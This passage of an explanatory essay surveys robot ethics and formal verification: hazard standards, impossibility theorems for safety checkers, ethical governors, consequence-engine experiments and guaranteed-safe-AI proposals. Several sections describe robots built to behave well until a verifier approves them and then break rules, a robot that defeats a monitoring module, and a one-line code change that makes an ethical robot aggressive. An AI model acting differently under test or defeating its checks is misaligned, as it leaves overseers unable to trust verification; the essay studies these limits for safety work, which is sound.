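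Cultures differ too. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, consider a robot that offers to set up a video call when its user looks lonely. The offer assumes that company is always welcome, but many cultures have customs of temporary seclusion. Hutler and colleagues think society should decide some trade-offs, such as the one between facial recognition and privacy, through democratic institutions. A vote can give designers a legitimate rule, though some users will still think it wrong.

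### Proving that a robot follows the wrong rule

Suppose the engineers choose "report every refusal to the daughter" and prove that the robot obeys it. Let E be the set of all possible executions of their model, P the set of executions that the rule permits, and H the set of executions in which nobody comes to harm. The proof establishes that

E ⊆ P,

which means that the robot never does anything the rule forbids. To conclude that the robot is harmless, they would also need

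P ⊆ H,

which means that the rule never permits anything harmful. The report about the antidepressant is a counterexample, because the rule permits it and it harms the resident. Nobody can prove the second statement without a formal definition of H, and a formal definition of harm is what the engineers lacked in the first place. They have to investigate it by validation instead.

Proving that a robot follows a rule therefore does not prevent harm that the rule permits, and may make that harm happen more consistently. A formally verified robot will tell the daughter about the antidepressant every time, as long as the proof's assumptions hold, while a badly programmed one might sometimes fail to.

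Sharkey would limit where people use robots. She thinks developers often describe safety features as ethics. For example, one well-known system decides when to remind patients about medicine. Its makers call it an ethical agent, but she suggests it is really a patient-reminder system. Labels like this may encourage people to give robots decisions that require understanding a social situation, and to forget that humans remain responsible for the results. In her view, caring for an older person is one of the roles that require moral understanding.

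Some of Sharkey's reasons are out of date, such as robots' poor understanding of language, which has improved enormously since 2017. Her question about how a robot could foresee all the consequences of its actions is still as hard to answer. But keeping robots out of care also has a downside. If nobody can visit at lunchtime, a resident without a robot may forget her tablets altogether. Sharkey accepts that robots can sometimes give people help they wouldn't otherwise get.

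### Looking for hazards without defining harm

Standards committees ask designers to look for hazards, and have mostly avoided writing a definition of harm for robots to follow. ISO 13482, an international safety standard that covers mobile servant robots, includes hazards such as battery charging, robot motion and incorrect autonomous decisions, but no ethical hazards, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020).

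The British standard BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices*, covers ethical hazards. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it in 2016 and replaced it in March 2023 with the current edition, BS 8611:2023. According to BSI's summary of that edition, ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones (BSI, 2023). The standard is a guide for designers and others, and its scope clause offers advice on dealing with these hazards "where possible".

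*RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) explains the method using the 2016 edition, which defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being, and an ethical hazard as a potential source of such harm. The edition lists 20 hazards and risks, including deception, addiction, loss of trust and infringements of privacy. BSI's *New robot standard addresses ethical hazards of automation*, which announced the edition, also mentions over-dependence on robots. Designers then assess and reduce the risks, much as a kettle's designers do.

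Winfield and Winkle try this on an imaginary robot teddy bear that talks, crawls and lets parents watch their child remotely. A child might play with it obsessively, so they suggest making the bear sometimes need sleep. Parents might rely on it too much as a child minder, a risk they consider so serious that they recommend removing the remote viewing. The designers of the care robot could examine its medication reports in the same way, and might decide to let the resident choose who receives them.

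This method relies on its users' judgement rather than a definition that a computer can evaluate, so two careful teams could reach different conclusions about the same robot. Winfield and Winkle call the method subjective and point out that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as excessive trust.

Menon and colleagues make the search for hazards more systematic by borrowing a technique from industrial safety. Participants take a function of the robot and ask what would happen if the user got more of it than she expected, or less, or got it early, late or never. In a trial with a humanoid called Ari, they listed 21 hazards, counting repeats across functions. BS 8611 did not fully cover two of them. One was that a user might start to doubt her own feelings because the robot keeps suggesting she is lonely. The five authors were the only participants, so the trial can't show how well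 the technique works for other people. They also ran short of time and did not analyse Ari's medication reminder.

### Harms with an exact definition

An engineer could reply that many harms don't need a theory of ethics. The care robot's specification might require that, at every time t:

- F(t) ≤ 50 newtons, where F is the force of the arm on a person
- x(t) ∉ Z, where x is the robot's position and Z is a forbidden zone, such as the top of the stairs
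- D(t) − D(t − 24 hours) ≤ d, where D is the total medicine dispensed so far and d is the most that the doctor allows in a day

These rules are exact, so engineers can test whether the robot obeys them or try to prove that it does. The approach is already familiar in medicine. Kim and colleagues describe pain-relief devices that let patients control their own medication but limit the total amount. Some privacy rules can be exact too, such as "no picture leaves the flat".

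Nobody has measured how much of the worry about robots such rules cover. In Winfield and Winkle's assessment of the teddy bear, only two of the thirteen hazards are physical (tripping over it and its battery overheating). Most of the others, such as deception and excessive trust, have no obvious numerical limit. But a count of hazards doesn't reflect their severity, and a teddy bear is weak. For a robot strong enough to lift a person, limits on force, speed and position probably cover a large share of the worst injuries its own movements could cause.

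Someone still has to choose the numbers and exceptions in an exact rule. If the forbidden zone includes the bathroom, it protects the resident's privacy but also keeps the robot out if she falls there. The limit on medicine could prevent a fatal overdose, but a robot that dispenses nothing also satisfies it, even when she needs her heart tablet.

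## Can any procedure certify every robot that is safe and reject every robot that is not?

Suppose the care robot's designers have settled on an exact, undisputed rule, such as "the arm never presses on a person with more than 50 newtons". A regulator might then want a program that takes any robot's control software and always correctly classifies it as safe or unsafe. Computer scientists have proved that no such program can exist. Their proofs build on a 1936 result about the limits of using one program to analyze another.

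### The halting problem

Some programs stop, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. It is often hard to tell which a program will do. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, no such number exists. Computers have checked every even number up to about four billion billion without finding one, but there might still be a larger one.

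In Pérez-Acle's example, the program opens a safe if it finds the number. A care robot could instead run the same search in the background and swing its arm as hard as it can if the search succeeds. The robot is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so anyone who could certify it would have solved a famous open problem.

The halting problem is the problem of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always do this. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, give a short version of the proof. Suppose somebody has written a program, Predictor, that always gives the right answer. Another programmer could then use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and does the following:

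1. It runs Predictor to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input.
2. If Predictor answers yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Predictor answers no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text as input, it loops forever if Predictor outputs that it will stop, and stops if Predictor outputs that it will loop forever. Predictor is wrong in both cases, so no program can make this prediction correctly every time.

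Running a program and waiting will show that it stops, if it does, but can't show that it never will. A program still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others don't. This is because a programmer can always write "first run Q, and if Q stops, print an insult", where Q is any program that never prints an insult itself. To know whether the new program ever prints an insult, one has to know whether Q stops.

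The theorem covers only questions about a machine's behaviour, and whether a robot hurts people is one of them. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a checker can decide questions about a machine's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

### Why robots need a proof of their own

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied Rice's theorem to agents, including robots. He described an agent as a policy that chooses the next action based on the history of everything the agent has perceived and done. He assumed that some histories are bad, but that an agent with a good history always has a good action available. He concluded that no general procedure can tell whether an agent's history will always stay good.

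Rice's theorem, however, is about programs that take an input, compute for as long as they need and may never produce an answer. A robot's control program repeats a cycle of sensing, planning and acting for as long as the robot is on, and it must respond within a fixed time in every cycle. A robot that paused to run Q to the end could miss its deadline. Robots might therefore have been easier to check than other programs.

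Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved that they are not. They describe behaviour as a stream of interactions. In each cycle the robot reads a situation s from its sensors and produces an output b, which may be "do nothing". A run is an endless sequence

(s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)(s₂, b₂)…

A robot satisfies a rule if the rule permits every run that the robot could produce.

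The proof works for any rule that is both non-trivial and regular. A rule is non-trivial if at least one robot satisfies it and at least one doesn't. It is regular if it meets two conditions:

- A run that breaks the rule still breaks it when the robot idles for a while beforehand.
- If a run in which the robot does nothing breaks the rule, it still does so when a period of activity comes first.

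The 50-newton rule is regular, because a blow still breaks it if the robot stood still for a week first. The rule "never move during the first minute after somebody switches you on" is not regular. A robot that moves after ten seconds breaks it, but would satisfy it if it idled for a minute first. A checker could in principle decide this rule for any robot by trying every sequence of sensor signals that fits into one minute.

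A robot that only idles can run any program Q in the background, a few steps in each cycle, and still respond on time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen join this idle robot to another one in a way that depends on whether doing nothing satisfies the rule.

A robot that does nothing satisfies the 50-newton rule, so we can join Q to a robot that breaks the rule, for example by hitting people. The joined robot stands still in the resident's kitchen while it runs Q. If Q stops, the robot starts to behave like the violent one. Otherwise, it stands still forever and hits nobody.

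A robot that does nothing breaks the rule "if the resident has fallen, alert her daughter within thirty seconds". For this rule, we can modify a robot that satisfies it so that it works normally while running Q in the background, but goes idle for good if Q ever stops. The robot always sends the alert if Q runs forever, but if Q stops, it fails to send the alert the next time the resident falls.

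Call the joined robot R(Q). In both cases,

R(Q) satisfies the rule if and only if Q never stops.

If a perfect checker existed, a programmer could find out whether Q stops by writing the control program of R(Q), which is a mechanical task, and giving it to the checker. Nobody would need to build R(Q), because the checker only reads its program. The answer "safe" would mean that Q never stops, and "unsafe" would mean that it does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no perfect checker.

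The proof assumes that the robot can run any computation or send it to an outside computer that reports back. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that a less ambitious checker is also impossible. No procedure can eventually approve every safe robot without also approving some unsafe ones.

Pérez-Acle proves similar results about small programs that an AI assistant writes and a gatekeeper has to judge. If a program is going to open the safe, the gatekeeper can confirm this by running it for long enough, but no finite record can establish that a program never will. A duty without a deadline is even harder to check. If every customer must eventually get an answer, the gatekeeper has no general way to confirm either that a program obeys the rule or that it breaks it. The same applies to a rule that an alert must eventually follow whenever the resident has fallen. Unless the rule sets a deadline, such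 as thirty seconds, a daughter who has heard nothing for an hour can't prove that the robot has broken it, because the alert could still come.

### Watching the robot as well as reading its program

Watching a robot as well as knowing its program cannot always establish that it is safe. In *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) considered an observer who knows the robot's program and can follow its actions for any finite time. They constructed a robot that runs 100 steps of a hidden program in each cycle, behaves properly while that program is running, and changes its behaviour if that program stops. This may happen after the observer leaves. The robot needs unlimited memory, since the hidden computation may take up more and more space.

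A different argument covers robots with limited memory. Suppose one robot is about to send a message to another, and the observer has a module that decides whether the message is, say, ethical. The module knows both robots' programs and any relevant data about their current states. It must always answer yes or no, and it must be small and fast enough to run on a robot. A programmer can therefore make a robot run the module before it sends a message to another robot with the same program, to find out whether the message will be ethical. If the answer is yes, the robot sends an unethical message, and if the answer is no, it sends an ethical one. The module is wrong in both cases, just as Predictor was wrong about Contrary.

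This argument assumes that the robot knows the other robot's program and current state. It also assumes a situation in which one possible message is acceptable and another isn't, and in which the choice between them depends only on the robot that receives the message. Finally, the robot must be able to consult the module, so the argument doesn't apply to a module too large to run on a robot with limited memory. Keeping a smaller module secret would make it much harder for anyone to build the robot that defeats it, but wouldn't make the module infallible.

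In 2022 the same two researchers extended the idea to tests in which a verifier chooses the situations and then announces a verdict. Their robot can follow the verifier's progress, so it behaves well until the verifier has approved it and then breaks the rule. They assume that a verifier that rejects a robot would have rejected it whichever situations the verifier chose, which they admit is a strong requirement. Some real products have behaved well only under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in millions of its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only while a test was running.

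### When the right choice depends on another program

Robots that have to judge software themselves may face the same problem as regulators. Englert and colleagues imagine a robot guard at a railway. An engineer with a criminal past has delivered software to control a set of points, along with its complete source code. On some input, the software might send a train towards people working on the track. The guard must let the engineer go if the software is harmless and detain her if it is malicious.

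No program can always choose correctly, even when one choice is clearly right, the guard has all the information it needs, and nothing happens by chance. This remains true even if the engineer promises that her software always finishes quickly. She could write software that reads an input of n symbols, runs a program Q for n steps, and sends the train towards the workers if Q stops within those steps. Every run is short, but some input is dangerous if and only if Q eventually stops.

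Englert and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, but it bears on a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues. According to Gumbau Mezquita, they argued that AI systems could be checked if they were restricted to finite machines that are certain to halt. The railway software shows that halting is not enough if inputs can be any length. If input length is also limited, a checker can in principle try every input. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for a single fixed machine, but objects that the check may take impossibly long and that the result may no longer apply once the machine modifies itself.

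### What a checker can still do

These theorems all concern a procedure that has to be right about every robot. They don't show that any particular useful robot is impossible to check. Jilk points out that it is easy to prove that an agent that never acts obeys a set of prohibitions. Researchers have also proved results about robots that do more. Jilk warns, however, that developers need a new proof whenever they change the software.

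A checker may also be allowed to answer "unknown". Logicians call a checker sound if it never approves an unsafe robot, and complete if it approves every safe one. The theorems rule out a checker that is both, but engineers can build one that is sound and incomplete. Suppose, for example, that a checker looks for this instruction just before the signal goes to the motors:

command = min(requested force, 50)

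The checker approves a program only if every route to the motors passes through an instruction that limits the commanded force to 50 newtons. If R(Q) contains this instruction, the checker can approve it without determining whether Q stops, because the program can't command more force than the limit. Otherwise it returns "unknown", even if Q runs forever and the robot is harmless. The manufacturer can easily fix this by adding the instruction and applying again. Somebody still has to establish that the arm's real force stays close to the commanded force, which depends on the motors and on how fast the arm is moving.

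Designers can restrict themselves to programs that a checker can handle, such as those with a fixed limit on every loop. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen likewise recommend "correctness-by-construction", meaning that engineers build the required properties in from the start instead of looking for them in a finished program. These restrictions can exclude useful designs. Jilk notes that rules simple enough for a computer to evaluate may forbid some good behaviour along with the bad.

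Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", modules that stop a robot from acting unethically while it is running. This seems too strong. A governor that receives each proposed action before it reaches the motors doesn't have to predict the robot's whole future. The robot also can't defeat it by doing the opposite of what it predicted, because the governor examines the action the robot has actually chosen. Jilk thinks such a governor would be fairly easy to build and verify, provided that a computer can evaluate the rules and some permitted action is always available. Those conditions are realistic for a limit on force but much less so for "act ethically", because nobody has defined it in a way that a governor could apply.

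Pérez-Acle similarly concludes that the gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. It doesn't have to classify every program correctly. A regulator who only has to approve robots that come with good evidence can leave many harmless robots off the list.

### The trouble with one kilobyte

Every real robot has a finite memory, and in principle this removes the halting problem. Suppose a machine's memory can be in N different states and nothing from outside affects it. Within N steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state. If it returns, it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker can therefore find out whether the machine ever stops by running it for N steps.

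The difficulty is the size of N. One kilobyte of memory consists of 8,192 bits, each of which can be 0 or 1, so it has

2⁸¹⁹² ≈ 10²⁴⁶⁶

possible states. A computer that had examined a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵ of them. A care robot is likely to have billions of bytes, and its sensors keep feeding new information into them. The robot that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture could handle numbers hundreds of digits long in a single kilobyte. Its limited memory would not help anyone find out in practice whether it will ever swing its arm.

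A time limit has the same drawback. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker can decide whether a program follows any of these rules if the rule applies only to the program's first T steps. But for some programs, a checker that is always right must run for almost as long as the T steps themselves would take. Certifying ten years of service might take nearly ten years' worth of computation and would cover only one sequence of sensor readings.

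These are worst cases, and engineers rarely have to examine every state separately. A model of the care robot's flat can have as few as 192 states if it leaves out everything that doesn't affect the alert. Model checkers can also handle very large groups of similar states at once. How much this helps depends on how the software is organised, and neural networks add other computational difficulties.

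### A limit on regulation?

Some writers draw sweeping conclusions from these theorems. In the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), Brcic and Yampolskiy list the "unverifiability of robot ethics" as proven and conclude that such results rule out 100% guarantees of security. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) compares the halting problem in significance to Descartes' "cogito, ergo sum" and calls the problem a fundamental limitation of all computational systems, including artificial agents. Jilk wants people who discuss the safety of general AI to stop using words such as "ensure" and "prove", although he accepts that formal methods may be useful in narrow applications.

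On a more modest reading, the theorems rule out only a universal checker, which nobody needs. Regulators approve kettles without a test that recognises every safe kettle, and they can require a robot's manufacturer to supply the evidence. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that makers of intelligent machines obtain official approval for each type by submitting a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one is routine. A manufacturer that can't find a proof doesn't get approval, even if its robot is safe.

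The modest reading is closer to what the theorems establish. Even if no procedure is right about every robot, someone may still be able to prove something about a particular robot. The sweeping conclusions tend to treat these two questions as the same. A proof about one robot would still depend on its assumptions, but that limit doesn't come from Turing's result.

The theorems matter more when somebody has to judge whatever programs arrive. An online shop might offer new skills for care robots, written by thousands of strangers, or a robot might write a short program each time the resident asks for something. A checker that rejects every program it can't verify may then turn away a lot of useful software, and some programmers may be trying to deceive it. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat a checker, and found that the difficulty comes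 from the designed programs and is not typical. However, random programs don't much resemble robot software. Englert and colleagues also warn that "most programs" is hard to define, because the proportion of difficult cases depends on how programs are encoded.

Englert and colleagues also worry that people will use the theorems as an excuse. If an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, the government responsible might call it an unfortunate but provably unavoidable exception. A manufacturer could try the same defence after its care robot hit someone. But the theorems show only that every checker fails on some possible robot, not that this robot was one of those, or that the manufacturer couldn't have chosen a simpler design and proved that its arm would stay within the limit.

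## What has been proved about robots built to act ethically?

No checker can be right about every robot, but researchers have proved results about a few robots they designed to act ethically. Much of this work builds on two designs. An ethical governor examines each action the robot's software proposes and can veto it. A consequence engine simulates every action open to the robot and picks the least harmful one.

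### Vetoing an action and choosing a better one

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, trace the first ethical governor to Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech, who designed it for autonomous weapons. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It describes the situation in logical statements, such as "the target is near a hospital", and compares them with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It vetoes the attack if it would violate any prohibition or fail to meet any obligation. Otherwise it looks for the weapon and firing position that would do the least damage to the surroundings.

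A governor in the care robot could block "send a picture" whenever its records include "the resident is undressed". But blocking actions would not help if she were about to trip over a rug, because preventing the fall requires action. Arkin later worked on a governor that intervenes in conversations between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. It monitors them and responds with words or gestures when it detects a problem, such as raised voices.

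The consequence engine developed by Alan Winfield's group in Bristol can also choose to intervene. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) imagine a robot and a person both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's possible moves and scores the resulting danger to each of them, where 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling into the hole.

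| Robot's move | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The engine then applies an if-then rule:

- If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose a move that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the move with the least dangerous outcome for the person.

In this example the robot turns right and bumps into her, although two of the other moves are safe for the robot. A governor with the rule "never collide with a person" would have vetoed the right turn, which is the only move that saves her.

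### The robot and the hole

Winfield and his colleagues tested the idea on e-pucks, wheeled robots small enough to hold in one hand. One had a consequence engine, and another stood in for the person. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Tracking cameras supplied the robots' positions, and twice a second a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. With so many moves to compare, the engine used a formula instead of the table's scores. The formula favoured moves towards the robot's goal and, more strongly, moves towards anyone in danger.

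When one "person" was in danger, the robot cut across its path every time, and the "person", also an e-puck, had collision avoidance that turned it away from the hole. The researchers then added a second "person" at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times (9%) and neither 14 times, so it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs.

In the 14 complete failures, the robot had time to rescue one e-puck but saved neither. Winfield (2014) found the reason in the videos and described it on his blog. The robot would start towards one e-puck, detect almost immediately that the other was also in danger, and change direction. Its engine recalculated every half-second and gave no preference to finishing a rescue already begun. The robot turned back and forth until it was too late to reach either e-puck.

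The successes depended on chance. The e-pucks never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one before the other. If the robot then rescued that one quickly, it might still reach the other.

Winfield's team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because they thought ethicists should write it. Even tossing a coin and sticking to the result would probably have saved somebody in many of the 14 failed runs. The robot could apply the if-then rule correctly every half-second and still rescue nobody. Proving that each choice is right therefore doesn't guarantee that a series of choices will end well.

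### A proof on a five-by-five grid

Running 33 trials can't show what a robot would do in every possible case. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to cover every case with model checking. The e-pucks moved through continuous space, which has no finite list of positions to check, so the researchers rewrote the engine in Java and put it in a simulated world of 25 squares.

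The hole is in the central square, and the robot and two people start in a column along one side. In each step the robot can travel in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Let h(a) be the total danger score of the two people if the robot takes action a, and r(a) the robot's own score. The program works in three steps:

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest h(a).
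2. Among those, it keeps the actions with the lowest r(a).
3. It takes whichever remaining action brings the robot closest to its goal.

The checker examined every possible sequence of moves and confirmed that the robot always reaches its goal. But Dennis and colleagues could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because in this model people sometimes do. In several situations the hole lies between the robot and a person about to step into it, so a robot travelling in a straight line would fall in before reaching the person.

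They did prove a narrower property for each person:

□((B danger ∧ B path) → □ ¬B fallen)

Here □ means "always" and B means "the robot believes", where a belief is an entry in the program's memory. The formula means that whenever the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it will never come to believe that she has fallen.

This held for both people, which was surprising because the robot could reach only one of them in time if they moved towards the hole together. It held because of a quirk of the grid. Neither person was in detectable danger until one of them had moved, and by then the robot had always gone to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both people were in danger, the hole blocked the way from that corner to the second person. The robot therefore never believed that it had a safe path to her, so the property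 did not apply to her. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In its results, the first person never falls into the hole and the second falls with a probability of 0.71875, so both stay out about 28% of the time.

| | E-puck trials | Grid model |
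|---|---|---|
| At least one person avoids the hole | 58% | 100% |
| Both avoid it | 9% | 28% |

The probabilities from the grid are correct for the grid, but they differ greatly from the trial results, mainly because the grid world differs from the physical one. The robot in the grid can cross the world in one step, while an e-puck needs several seconds to reach anyone. The people in the grid move or wait by chance, while the e-pucks standing in for people headed steadily for the hole, and small differences in their starting times and directions determined which of them survived. The back-and-forth turning that ruined 14 trials depends on travel time, which the grid leaves out almost entirely.

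Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the person or the robot falling into the hole, or either of them having a collision. The checker covered all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. The engine selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action.

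This proof doesn't depend on a particular arrangement of squares, but it assumes the predictions are correct. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless action that leaves only harmful ones to follow. It treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances, which Dennis and colleagues think is too simple for many situations, especially for robots in the home, where privacy can conflict with the need to report, for example, that someone has refused a tablet.

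### Programs on paper and programs in machines

The philosopher James Fetzer described the general problem in a 1988 article, *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. He distinguished a program as a piece of logic from the same program running on a physical machine. Mathematicians can prove things about the logic, just as they can about triangles. But a claim about what the machine will do is a prediction about a physical object, so some of the evidence for it has to come from experience.

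Several computer scientists replied angrily that nobody in their field had claimed otherwise. They had a point, and engineers rely on calculations about bridges in much the same way. But Fetzer's distinction is easy to forget. Dennis and colleagues say their checker runs the actual program instead of a separate model of it, which ensures that the results "truly apply to the real system". This removes one possible source of error, but the proof still doesn't cover the processor, the sensors or the floor. In the grid study, even the program checked was different from the one the e-pucks had used, which was written in Python and scored moves differently.

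The gap between beliefs and facts is at least as important. Suppose the care robot's manufacturer proves that if the robot believes it can reach the resident in time, it will never believe she has fallen. This property covers only the robot's beliefs, so it could still hold while she was lying behind the sofa, out of the camera's view. It might also hold for a robot with a cloth over its camera, because that robot would not see her fall.

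Later work tied the proof more closely to a real robot. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues built an ethical layer for NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They kept the module that makes ethical decisions separate from the rest of the software, and a tool automatically translated the module's Python code into a form the checker could examine. They tested the layer with Asimov's laws, which they accepted have obvious shortcomings.

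When the module had two options to compare, the checker examined 1,192 states and took less than a minute to check each of the three laws. With three options, the researchers gave up on the check after a week. They set the checker to ignore inconsistent inputs, such as option A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. Even so, the model had 1,708,076 states, and checking each law took between 64 and 77 hours. The real robot compared five options when it rescued another NAO, although Bremner and colleagues argue that checking three is enough.

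The researchers acknowledge that nobody can show that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, but they can show that it acts for the right reasons, given the information it has. That information comes from a simulation which assumes, among other things, that people walk in a straight line to an object and don't know which objects are dangerous. A resident who turns back for her spectacles violates the first assumption. The NAO robot could cope with some errors because it recalculated about once a second. In one rescue, its predicted travel times were wrong, but it still intercepted the other robot from the side.

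### Plans that arrive with labels

ETHAN, a program for uncrewed aircraft, relies even more on the information it receives. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues designed it for emergencies when the aircraft's usual rules are not enough (*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, 2016). A separate planner generates several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate, such as "do not collide with people". ETHAN ranks these violations by seriousness and chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it chooses the one with fewer violations.

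To verify ETHAN, the researchers replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with random labels, then used a model checker to check every combination of labels. This confirmed that ETHAN selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other plans have worse labels.

Suppose an aircraft's engine fails and the planner suggests two places to land. It labels the road "may hit people" and the field "breaks a rule of the air", so ETHAN chooses the field. If a school is holding a picnic there and the planner has no information about it, the aircraft may hit the children even though ETHAN has done what the researchers proved it would do. Using random labels makes the proof stronger in one respect, since it holds however badly the planner performs. But the checker has no information about the actual field or road, so it can't detect a false label.

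Dennis and Slavkovik find the same dependence throughout machine ethics. Researchers tend to assume that a robot will have complex and subtle information about its situation, but seldom state this assumption. Arkin's team was an exception, because it openly made the major assumption that a weapon could identify its targets accurately in the confusion of war.

Some labels are much harder to produce than others. Dennis and Fisher point out that a simulation can predict a collision but is little use for detecting a threat to someone's free will. It would probably also be poor at tracking how private information spreads within a small group, such as a family and its health workers.

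The ranking may be wrong too. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that asking the people affected about their values is not enough to guarantee that an ethical robot is correct. They call for a more systematic account of which properties such a robot should have.

### One changed line of code

Even a robot with accurate information and a sensible ranking can do harm if somebody alters it. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested this with two NAO robots and a game. One robot played a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other knew the answer and could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either one. The researchers assumed that the correct button brought a reward and the wrong one a penalty.

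The knowing robot predicted where each option would leave both players. It calculated a value q_h for the human's result and q_r for its own, with higher values for ending up further from the wrong button. It then chose the option with the highest overall value, q. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the line of code that defined q:

- **Ethical, q = q_h.** When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot waved its arms and pointed to the right one. Otherwise it did not interfere.
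- **Competitive, q = q_r.** The robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did.
- **Aggressive, q = −q_h.** When the human headed for the correct button, the robot pointed to the wrong one. When the human was already making a mistake, it did nothing.

The robot made predictions in the same way in all three experiments. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building an ethical robot also makes it easier to build an unethical one, because both kinds of robot need to predict what people will do and what will hurt them. This gives some support to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who prefer machines that are merely safe. A lawn mower with a blade guard, for example, has no model of its owner's preferences that a swindler could exploit.

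A proof about the ethical version would not cover the other two. If the manufacturer repeated the check after every update, it would detect both the change and innocent mistakes, such as a stray minus sign. But someone who wanted an aggressive robot could skip the check. Vanderelst and Winfield consider making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before they can operate, but doubt that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They think preventing misuse requires laws.

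### Guarantees relative to a model of the world

Some researchers want to extend formal proof to much more capable AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world
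- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification in the world model

The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than rule out harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a £59 million programme along these lines, with Dalrymple as its director.

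The proposal's guarantees are explicitly relative to a model, and the dispute is about whether anyone can build one that is good enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model precisely, such as human bodies and societies. Even with perfect equations, engineers would need detailed measurements of the starting conditions and would have to keep inspecting physical equipment to make sure it still matched the model.

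Supporters can reply that a cautious model doesn't have to predict everything. To avoid collisions, the care robot doesn't need to know whether the resident will go to the sofa or turn back. Its model can allow her to move in any direction at up to two metres a second. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and its camera may misplace her by 10 centimetres, she can be up to 70 centimetres closer than the robot calculated, so the planner always has to allow for that distance as well as the robot's own stopping distance.

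However, a robot that always stays that far away can't hand her a cup of tea. To let it come closer, the engineers have to make stronger assumptions about her behaviour or allow gentle contact. It is also unclear how to model embarrassment or loneliness cautiously. The critics' objections are therefore more convincing against broad promises such as "this system will do no harm" than against claims about precise physical properties.

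Bengio and his colleagues have since worked on a way to avoid relying on a single model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would consider many possible explanations of the world and estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. If the estimate were too high, the system would block the action, much as an ethical governor does. This accounts for uncertainty better than using one confident model, but the estimate could still be badly wrong if none of the explanations was close to the truth.

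By 2026 AI systems had become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so producing the proof now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. AI may also help write world models, as Dalrymple and his colleagues hope. But a world model, unlike a proof, has to be checked against observations of the world.

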